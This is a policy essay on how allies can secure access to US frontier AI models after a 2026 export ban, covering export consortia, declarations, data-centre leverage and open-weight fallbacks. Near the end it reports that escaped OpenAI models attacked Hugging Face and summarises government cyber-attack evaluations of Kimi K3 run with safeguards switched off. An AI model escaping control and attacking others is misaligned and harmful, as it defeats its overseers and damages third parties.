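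Industry groups had filed 78 applications by July. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The department also announced a second route, opening on November 30, for groups that companies form for a particular foreign deal.

Shortly before the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would soon name more than two dozen American "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The label is confusing because the programme's rules reserve the term "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign firms that supply the hardware or models in a package for their home country. A French developer could therefore supply the model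 in a package for France if the US Commerce Secretary decided that this served American interests.

According to the American AI Exports Program's *AI Consortia* page, the consortia get official advocacy, faster processing of licence applications and priority access to federal financing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that officials can also refer consortia to the Export-Import Bank, which launched its ExportAI initiative in May 2026.

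All of these benefits go to the sellers, and even they have no guarantee of a licence or a loan. A ministry that buys a package has only the rights its contract gives it against the companies. The US government could still refuse a licence for the chips or order the developer to stop serving foreigners.

### Why sell, and what the June order did to the pitch

Leicht and his co-authors argue for such packages in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). They think the United States should become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative, and that companies won't achieve this by themselves. Many importers can't judge AI's long-term value to them. Exporters have trouble coordinating and raising money, and they prefer lucrative customers to strategically important ones.

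The paper therefore recommends that the government concentrate on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South. Officials would help companies form consortia, find out what foreign governments want and reduce the risk of lending to poorer countries.

This would widen access where the obstacle is money. A country that could not outbid an American bank for computing capacity might get a data centre and a model through cheap credit. It would also become more dependent on the United States, which is partly the aim. That aim gives the US government a reason to be a reliable supplier, since customers who fear a sudden cut-off will look for other suppliers.

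Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June order did this damage. Cameron Kerry, now at Brookings, was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of international email. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed foreigners. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry thinks an order that cut off only foreigners sent them the same message.

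Kerry also counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Many of those must have started before June, so the number doesn't measure the effect of the order. On the other side, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI with the United States on June 25, while the ban was still in force. Signing required little of them, however, and a government can resent a supplier that it can't yet replace. Sales would be a better test, but the first consortia have had only a few weeks to make any.

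### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The June declaration came from Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to secure the supply chains behind AI. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. By the following June it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean reports complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

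MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June declaration as a commitment by the signatory governments to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. American developers wanted this policy, and the signatories still had no access to Fable 5 when they agreed to it.

Ten governments went further on November 15 by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

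The only passage about partners' access is in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The rest concerns protecting the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that AI depends on. The signatories agree that this is a shared task and resolve to set up working groups. No signatory has to supply chips, computing capacity or models, and there is no procedure for settling disputes.

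The signatories endorse joint efforts against "economic coercion" and supply-chain disruptions, so an ally that suddenly lost access to a model could still cite the text to argue that Washington had done what it condemned. China objects to the whole approach. The US broadcaster VOA quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as opposing closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

The declaration did not protect its signatories from new US controls. The Commerce Department announced its November chip rule on the Sunday they signed, and filed the text the next day. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists five countries that now need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. Singapore had helped to found Pax Silica and had just signed the declaration.

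Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore can get chips without a licence, but its local competitor can't. Israel is another founder, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that design advanced chips and lack prior approval, because their country's status prevents them from qualifying for an exemption.

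Different parts of the US government handled these two documents. The State Department ran the negotiations for the declaration. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of stating in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. An ally that negotiates with diplomats would therefore need a promise that also binds the officials who issue licences.

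### The EU, Britain and Japan

The EU's clearest written terms on AI supply are in an August 2025 joint statement on trade with the United States. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. The statement is not legally binding, and its AI terms cover chips, not models.

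Governments have held further talks through Pax Silica. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* cites a Financial Times report that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the first ten signatories. Signing would not give them any right of access to models, because the declaration contains none.

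Britain and Japan each signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in the autumn of 2025. Both are non-binding memoranda about cooperation on research, standards and exports, so neither can guarantee access. Washington suspended work under the British deal that December because it was unhappy with progress in wider trade talks. The suspension gives some support to Leicht's forecast that officials would use technology as a bargaining chip, although British customers did not lose access to any model as a result.

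### Reasons to keep control

Many American officials would see an unconditional guarantee as a mistake. BIS presents the November rule as a way to stop restricted buyers from getting around its existing controls. Carnegie reports that after the United States restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly out of concern about diversion to China, smugglers responded by turning to Southeast Asia. A permanent guarantee to any one country could attract them there next.

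Carnegie also argues that Washington would lose its influence over countries that do not share its interests if chips were sold freely. Its main example is the Gulf states. Earlier administrations refused the UAE its present status because they feared the technology would leak to China, and critics of the Trump administration still fear this.

The same worry applies to models. A promise to serve every company in an allied country would cover the local subsidiaries of Chinese firms, which could use their accounts to distill the models. It would also cover companies like the South Korean one whose reported links to China alarmed US officials in June.

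These are good reasons to attach conditions, and some are already strict. The November rule sets a low limit on remote computing power for Chinese companies. WilmerHale note that the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. Carnegie put that allowance at about 1,700 H100s, so the November limit is fewer than 850.

The case for control is weaker for trusted allies. Carnegie warns that shutting them out could lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop helping restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, which would help Chinese chip makers more than a few extra exports to Europe would.

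### No enforceable guarantee

| Arrangement | What it covers | Legal form | What partners give | If the United States stops supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 (repealed) | Chips and model weights | US regulation | Security standards, and an agreement in return for a higher cap | BIS could change the rule |
| UAE rule, 2026 | Chips for approved buyers | US regulation | Military support, investment and controls on diversion | BIS can change the list |
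| Saudi partnership, 2025 | Chips, infrastructure and undefined "systems" | Memorandum | Land, energy and investment | No published remedy |
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, models and applications | Government support for sellers | Payment for the package | Only what the buyer's contract provides |
| US–EU joint statement, 2025 | Chips | Political statement | Planned purchases and security rules | No remedy |
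| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Protection of supply chains | Political declaration | Cooperation on security | No remedy |

The Gulf governments may have private assurances that go further. Neither they nor Washington has said so, and a secret assurance would be hard to enforce.

A real guarantee would have to be much more specific than any of these texts. The table below sketches one for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and Denmark.

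| What the clause must settle | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Models | Every model that a US developer sells to American businesses, no more than 30 days after its American release |
| Customers | Danish companies and public bodies that pass the same checks as American ones |
| Amount of use | The same prices and usage limits as in the United States, with reserved capacity for hospitals and cyber agencies |
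| Grounds for suspension | Written evidence of diversion, theft or serious misuse |
| Scope and length | Only the customers involved, for 14 days unless a joint panel extends it |
| Service during a dispute | Essential services keep the model or move to an agreed older one |
| Remedy | Automatic compensation, and Denmark may suspend its own side of the bargain |

The clause defines the models by what American customers can buy, because a list of names would be out of date within months. It must also mention the amount of use, because a developer could otherwise comply while allowing very little. Anthropic's entry-level limit in early 2026 was 30,000 input tokens a minute. At that rate, a Danish agency with a billion tokens of old software to check would need 23 days just to submit it. At the later limit of 500,000, the agency would need about 33 hours.

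Denmark would need promises from both the US government and the developer. The government doesn't own the models, so it can only promise not to block them. A developer can promise to serve Danish customers, but it can't disobey an export order. If Denmark had only the developer's contract, another letter like the one in June would override it, and with only the government's promise, Denmark could still be left without service by a chip shortage.

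The American government's promise would also need a firm basis in American law. A president can make an executive agreement alone, but a later president can usually abandon it just as easily. Denmark would be safer if Congress limited the Commerce Department's power to restrict access to hosted models for allies covered by the agreement. Even a binding treaty might not guarantee access, because trade agreements normally contain an exception for essential security interests, and the United States has long insisted that each country decides for itself when the exception applies. The agreement would have to define that exception narrowly or let a panel review its use.

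Speed is the hardest part of the remedy. International arbitration usually takes a year or more, but the June 2026 ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an award in 2027 would have come too late to help a hospital that lost its model. The sketch therefore relies on terms that take effect without a ruling, such as the expiry date and the agreed older model.

Washington might be more willing to accept a modest version that only forbids treating allied customers worse than American ones. Officials could still withhold a dangerous model from everyone, and developers would not have to reserve capacity for anyone. But a ban on foreigners alone would break the agreement, so any restriction would again affect American companies too. Allies could check compliance only if they saw the criteria for approving customers, which the administration has so far kept secret.

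## Trading sites and energy for guaranteed access

An ally such as Denmark has little to withhold if Washington breaks a promise of access. In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes that the ally bargain with American companies instead. It would host data centres that the companies need, and supply them with electricity only as long as the companies kept providing their newest models.

### How the deal would work

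Leicht describes compute-for-access deals only briefly, but the logic has five steps:

1. The host country offers a site with power and fast permits, and perhaps cheap electricity.
2. In return, the company promises in a contract always to provide its frontier models there.
3. The company spends billions of dollars on the data centre.
4. If the company stops providing the models, the host may cut off the power.
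5. To avoid that loss, the company lobbies the US government against any restriction that would make it break its promise.

The first four steps protect the host from the company's own decisions. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht worries that suppliers will squeeze importers as OPEC, the oil exporters' group, has squeezed oil buyers. For example, a developer might reassign chips from Danish customers to a training run and blame a technical fault. An ordinary contract gives the customer little protection against this, because the customer can't easily disprove the excuse. A developer that risked losing a whole data centre would have a strong reason to restore the customers' computing capacity.

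An export order is harder to deal with because the company can't lawfully disobey it. Against an order, everything depends on the fifth step.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a host country should ask for parity with the American commercial market, meaning that a developer that sells a model to American businesses would also have to sell it to businesses in the host country. Parity in government contracts or in restricted programmes such as Glasswing would be harder to get, and would depend more on shared security standards than on hosting data centres.

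Leicht prefers a deal with a company to one with the US government, because the government can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. In the talks over Britain's technology deal, American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But companies also change their minds. Leicht says OpenAI backed away from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Withdrawing cost OpenAI little because it had not yet built much, so a host gains leverage only after construction.

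No country is known to have such a guarantee. Leicht says the UAE was in no position to ask for one, since it had trouble even getting permission to import the chips. OpenAI's project in Norway, which Microsoft has largely taken over, came too early for guaranteed access to seem urgent.

### What a three-month power cut would cost

Suppose Denmark hosts a new 100-megawatt site, the developer stops serving Danish businesses, and Denmark cuts the power for three months. In the Carnegie model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so the cut could cost up to about $600 million in revenue.

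In the same model, a three-month delay before opening costs only $178 million. But chips that sit idle after opening lose value as newer ones arrive, so the owner never recovers most of the lost rent.

| Who | Loss over three months |
|---|---|
| Owner of the data centre | Up to about $600 million in revenue, less the electricity it no longer buys |
| Customers using the site | Service, or the extra cost of finding it elsewhere |
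| Host country | Less than about $30 million in electricity sales, some tax revenue and its reputation with investors |
| US government | Some tax revenue at most |

The electricity figure assumes American prices, at which power costs less than 5% of the site's revenue. If the host cut off the power, the owner would lose about $20 for every dollar the host's power company lost, which makes the threat fairly believable. The power company might lose less by selling the electricity to someone else.

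The owner's loss could be much smaller than $600 million. The model assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour, but older chips earn less, and at half that rent the loss would be about $300 million. If the owner had spare machines in another country, it could also move customers there and keep much of the income, so the host's threat is weakest when chips are plentiful. Moving customers would have been hard in early 2026, when chips were scarce, but will be easier if the fall in rents that November continues.

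Retaliation by the Danish government might also hurt Danish users. Anthropic kept its older models running during the June ban. If the site in Denmark were serving those models to Danish hospitals, cutting the site's power could take away the AI they still had. Denmark would be wise to start with a milder measure, such as ending an electricity discount or claiming the right to rent part of the site to another developer.

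The biggest problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that almost none of the harm from the power cut falls on the government that ordered the restriction. The cut therefore puts pressure on that government only if the company can persuade it to change its decision.

### What the company would want in return

Leicht acknowledges that a company would accept this risk only if the host offered enough in return. The Carnegie figures allow a rough estimate of how much that would be.

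Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance each year of a three-month power cut that costs it $570 million, after savings on electricity. Its expected loss is $57 million a year, or about $480 million in present value over the model's twelve years at a 6% discount rate. That total is probably too high, because it treats the chips as always new.

Opening a year sooner is worth about $550 million to the owner, so a host that could bring the opening forward by a year would roughly compensate the owner for the risk. Halving the price of electricity would be worth only about $220 million, less than half of the expected loss, and the host would have to pay for the discount.

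If the company instead saw a 30% chance of a cut each year, its expected loss would be about $1.4 billion, more than it would gain by opening two years early. So the guarantee costs the company more as a ban becomes more likely, which is when the host most needs it. A host that wants one should ask before the next dispute with Washington. Leicht seems to recognise this, having told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that events were moving faster than expected and that there had seemed to be another year to arrange such deals.

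### Larger sites and several hosts

Leicht suggests offering a full gigawatt. A three-month cut at a site that size could cost about $6 billion in revenue. That would be a serious loss for most companies, but it is less than 1% of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

Several hosts could do more damage by acting together. If five countries each hosted one gigawatt, they would together have roughly 5% of the AI data-centre capacity that Epoch AI expects worldwide in 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share would probably be enough to do real damage, if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. They compare this to the influence of OPEC's members. Marks's *The Landlord Question* says Saudi Arabia is considering a version of the idea, a national exchange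 for computing capacity that would help it shape long-term prices.

But each host would have a reason to abandon a joint shutdown. If Denmark, France and Japan cut the power, customers would pay more for chips in Norway, and Norway would gain by keeping its site running. Washington could also split the group by exempting one or two members. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a producer state can restore access selectively and ask for concessions in return, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. A joint agreement would need to commit every host to act whenever one lost access, a demanding commitment for countries that still had theirs.

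### Who owns the site

The threat to cut power works best when the company that promised access also owns the data centre. Most frontier developers rent, so a power cut would often hurt a cloud company that had promised nothing. The host country could make the owner's right to electricity depend on whether its tenant provides the promised access. The owner would then probably demand compensation from the tenant, or refuse to rent to a developer that was on bad terms with the US government.

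Enforcement is harder still at a site shared by several developers, because cutting its power would punish developers that had kept their promises, along with their customers.

If the host pays for the data centre itself, leverage shifts from the host to the developer. Leicht points out in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that a country that buys a data centre is largely stuck with it. The developer may have required it to run only that developer's models, or supplied chips designed to run them especially well. Under the deal announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 was to buy and operate large numbers of Nvidia chips, so switching them off would mostly hurt G42.

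The host's leverage over American owners is also limited. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost of a data centre, and an owner could ship much of it out if the host allowed it. The owner also has to replace the chips every few years and needs US permission to export new ones to many countries, so a host that cut the power might get no more chips. War on the Rocks describes American data centres in the Gulf as a way for Washington to bind its partners to American rules, which is almost the reverse of what Leicht wants them to do.

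The data centres that open fastest may also be the hardest to shut down. Many American sites open quickly because they generate their own power from gas. To shut down such a site, a host would have to stop its gas supply or withdraw a permit. The host should secure the right to do so before construction starts.

### Whether the lobby would win

Leicht hopes Nvidia, Anthropic and other companies will ask officials to exempt countries where they have data centres. Leicht thinks this modest request might succeed if it gives even one person involved in the decision a reason to speak up for allies.

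Some evidence suggests that officials protect American companies' investments abroad. The November 2026 chip rule made it harder to send advanced chips to five countries but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. Officials may have done this because they trust American companies more, so the exemption doesn't show that lobbying works.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying on export controls and other subjects in the second quarter of 2026, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Commerce imposed the June ban the same quarter. A company with $600 million at risk could afford to spend far more, but lack of money was probably not why Anthropic failed to prevent the ban.

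The companies may not even agree with one another, and a host that relied on Amazon to oppose restrictions might find that Amazon had helped cause one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the June crackdown to Amazon, even though it is one of Anthropic's main investors and builds data centres for the company. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology executives warned the administration about the model's security risks. Amazon says only that governments often ask its advice on such risks.

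Leicht's own earlier analysis of export deals raises another doubt. Leicht wrote that a developer on good terms with the administration would be unlikely to risk that relationship for any foreign deal. A developer on bad terms has less to lose, but officials are also less likely to listen to it. A host's best partner may be a company such as Nvidia, which sells to many developers and wants as many foreign customers as possible.

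### What the June ban tells a host

Countries that hosted American data centres also lost access in June 2026, because Anthropic shut the two models down worldwide. A threat by a host country to cut power to the data centres would have come too late. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

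There is no sign that hosts helped end the ban. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

This is still weak evidence about what would happen if Americans kept a model and foreigners lost it. No host had a contractual guarantee of access to enforce. American customers lost the models too, and would have pressed for the same outcome as any hosts that complained. The ban also lasted only 18 days, too short a time for a power cut to have done anyone much harm.

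In the interview, held while Fable 5 was still offline, Leicht called the episode "a red herring" because a model that nobody can use does not violate parity. The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that companies could do anything if the government decided to cut off access. Leicht replied that parity is meant for milder cases. If officials were content to let every American business have a model, they couldn't think it very dangerous, so their objection to foreign customers would be weak enough for a lobby to overcome.

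The June order is a problem for this argument because it cited national security but restricted only foreigners. Anthropic shut off access for everyone only because it could not check users' nationality. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests why officials might see foreigners as the main danger, although Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If officials fear that a model will reach China through an ally, the prospect of losing rent on a data centre is unlikely to stop them from restricting that ally's access.

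The partial return of Mythos 5 came closer to a selective ban, since approved American organisations regained access before foreign ones. Nothing suggests that having data centres got a country access sooner. But Mythos 5 was never on general sale, so Leicht's parity clause would not have covered it.

A compute-for-access deal therefore looks more useful against a developer's commercial decisions, or against officials who want to favour American businesses during a chip shortage, than against a security order. The first two cases may prove more common.

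### Leicht's earlier doubts

In July 2025 Leicht called building data centres an "unattractive business" for most middle powers, because they would compete with great powers and Gulf states that could build faster, on a larger scale and with cheaper energy. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht also compared their plans with the oil market, where a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5% of world production. At best, the UAE might reach 5% to 10% of the world's compute. The EU's gigafactories and France's larger projects together would have perhaps 2% in early 2027, if the EU built on time.

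Most other projects were for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips. Leicht called this range "No Man's Land" because the projects were too small to influence the market and not designed for any particular national need.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to compute-for-access deals. The American company pays for the data centre and finds the customers, so the host doesn't have to run a profitable computing business. A site that earns little for the host could still be worthwhile if it secured access for the rest of the economy. But the deal doesn't solve the problem of scale, and a small site gives the company little reason to oppose its own government.

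The trade also requires speed, because Leicht thinks a developer would want a large site within 18 to 24 months. Of the nine countries outside the United States in the Carnegie comparison, only the UAE is clearly that fast. The estimates are national averages for sites a tenth the size of the gigawatt site Leicht proposes, which might take longer. A country could beat its average at a well-prepared site, such as the French ones that already have land permits and nearby power. Most middle powers would have to speed up their permits and grid connections before they had much to trade.

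### Chip equipment, minerals and markets

Some allies have leverage that acts more directly on the US government. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Japan make chipmaking equipment, and South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need. Leicht suggests that a coalition of these countries could supply such goods exclusively to the United States and its partners in return for chips. If Washington refused, they could limit supplies or, at the extreme, threaten to sell to China. Leicht's coalition would want the chips to train its own model, but it could demand access to American models in the same way.

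This threat would worry Washington more than the threat of shutting down a data centre, because it affects the whole American AI industry. But it would work slowly, since existing chip factories would keep running for a while, whereas a developer can withdraw a model in an evening. Allies also need chips, so a long dispute would hurt them too.

The United States could also block part of the threat. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could use these rules to stop a Dutch sale to China, though the rules would not force ASML to supply anyone.

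Retaliation might be worse than the original restriction. Leicht expects that the United States could respond with tariffs on unrelated goods, less intelligence sharing or pressure on European security, including over Ukraine. It could also withhold chips and the AI coding tools that software engineers increasingly depend on. A power cut under a signed contract is less provocative because the company agreed to it in advance, but the US government did not agree to it and might treat the cut as an attack on American property.

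Minerals give most allies less bargaining power. Australia and Canada have large reserves, but China dominates processing. An ally that withheld ore could push American buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and it would not disrupt data centres that are already running.

A large market gives allies some protection even if they make no threats. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers already have a reason to oppose a ban on foreign users, because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. They add that the June order overrode this commercial interest. A chip shortage would weaken that interest further.

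*A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* sets out Leicht's preferred long-term approach, in which a middle power controls an industry that AI needs before it can have much effect in the real world. One example from the interview is a robot factory in which an American model suggests improvements, sensors measure the results, and the data go back to the model's developer. Cutting off the factory's access to the model would hurt the American company at once, even if the host country didn't retaliate. This is probably the least provocative kind of leverage, but it takes years to build. Leicht concedes that if American AI pulls far enough ahead, the United States could do much more harm by cutting off an ally than the ally could do in return.

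### Satellites, encryption and oil

Allies have relied on American technology before and have not always trusted assurances about it. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that even close allies will duplicate a service if one country can switch it off.

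They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. A compute-for-access deal is meant to turn this into an advantage by giving those shareholders something to lose.

Frontier AI differs from GPS in its costs. A satellite signal can serve another user at no extra cost, while each AI request takes up chips. A country that has built its own satellite system can use it for many years, but a rival AI model starts to fall behind as soon as its developer stops investing. Europe could replace GPS without matching a competitor whose costs at least doubled every year. Distrust may therefore be just as strong this time without leading Europe to build an AI equivalent of Galileo.

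An ally might want a committee for AI like COCOM, through which Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Washington would then have to consult the ally before restricting a model. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still covers goods with both civilian and military uses. But COCOM's members were restricting an adversary's access, whereas in June 2026 allies were also denied access. COCOM also dealt with machines and blueprints, which a buyer keeps after delivery, while an AI customer needs the supplier's cooperation every day.

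American controls on encryption in the 1990s are the most encouraging precedent for Leicht's lobby. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Companies objected, researchers published the methods, and programmers shared the software freely. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Commercial pressure can evidently help defeat a security control, but in this case anyone could also copy the software almost for free. Outsiders cannot copy a closed model from its developer's servers so easily. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that a control can do real harm while it is failing. An AI restriction that took even two years to collapse would outlast several generations of models.

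Woodward and Rogoyski, like Leicht, compare access to AI most directly with energy supply. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those that governments use to secure fuel, including advance consultation and remedies. Leicht objects that a country can't stockpile AI tokens as it can store oil or winter gas. An oil importer can live off its reserves while diplomats negotiate or lobbyists press its case, but when a hosted model goes offline, its users need another one that is already running.

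## Fallbacks: national inference, open-weight models and joint development

A country that loses access to a frontier model can replace it most quickly with a weaker model on machines it already controls. A country with such machines has inference sovereignty, meaning it can run capable models at home whether or not it trained them. Inference sovereignty would not have restored European cyber agencies' access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it would have let a hospital that relied on Fable 5 keep working that weekend.

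### What a government has to own

Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models by itself. They suggest that smaller countries buy four cheaper things instead.

| What the government buys | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign company or government withdraws a model |
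| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market ignores local needs |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials can't judge or operate the models they have |

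To switch models in an emergency, a government needs chips it can use at once, a stored copy of the weights, and software that can send requests to a different model. It also needs staff who have practised the switch, because two models given the same instructions may produce quite different answers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend testing the switch regularly and having at least two independent suppliers as well as the open-weight fallback. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

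At these prices, a government has to choose which services to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski would cover sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, so hospitals, power companies and the national cyber agency are natural candidates. The insurer in Copenhagen would have to arrange its own fallback.

Much routine security work, including sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first, does not need a frontier model. It is harder to rely on an older model to find unknown flaws before an attacker does. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call such a model "a floor, not parity".

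Leicht wants to keep these systems small for a different reason. *Import Imperatives* compares running a whole economy on national models and chips to running it on wartime infrastructure in peacetime, which would bankrupt the country before the emergency came. Leicht would reserve secure national machines for security work and import the rest.

### What national programmes have bought

Many governments are spending on AI, but the UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment, according to the Sovereign AI Index from CNAS, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. About 70% of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that a country which builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on another American supplier.

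A country that runs its own copy of a model on American chips still depends on its chip supplier, but it would have much longer to respond to a ban on new chips than to the withdrawal of a hosted model.

Britain shows what a rich country can buy when it has no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind started in London, but Google's parent company owns it. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) within a year of the government's January 2025 plan, largely because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The government has also set aside £500 million to back domestic AI companies and plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030.

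Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials don't claim to be catching up with the frontier. The machine might still be able to take over when a hosted model fails, but Britain would have to reserve some capacity in advance. Chips in use for training can't also process a hospital's requests, and a group of British companies has been using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

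### The test of Kimi K3

The value of a national data centre depends on the model it runs, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but defenders need many of the same skills to find a flaw and show that it is serious.

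The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

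| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network compromises in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

On these results, Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute for Mythos 5. It may compare better with the models that most people can use. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A cyber agency that has not passed a developer's vetting might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which completes almost no advanced security requests.

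The simulated network was also easier than most real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route into it. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network if it already has some access.

Defenders have relied on open-weight models in at least one real case. When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

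### How far behind they are now

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with the subject and the measure used. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI had tested V4-Pro on a wider range of subjects that spring and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed it holding steady.

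Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, looked much closer to the frontier at first. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index on the day it launched in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Kimi's score as 47, against 65 for the newly released Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

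The engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose figures a Japanese news site summarised in December, avoided this problem by using one fixed version of an index for every model. By that measure, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, it matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. Most of the major open-weight models trailed by two to six months on release. The gap then grows until the next release, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it had reached 93 days by December 3.

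Together, these estimates suggest a gap of two to four months in general ability and about half a year in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate that the gap could widen to up to nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips in other Asian countries and American companies have made distillation harder.

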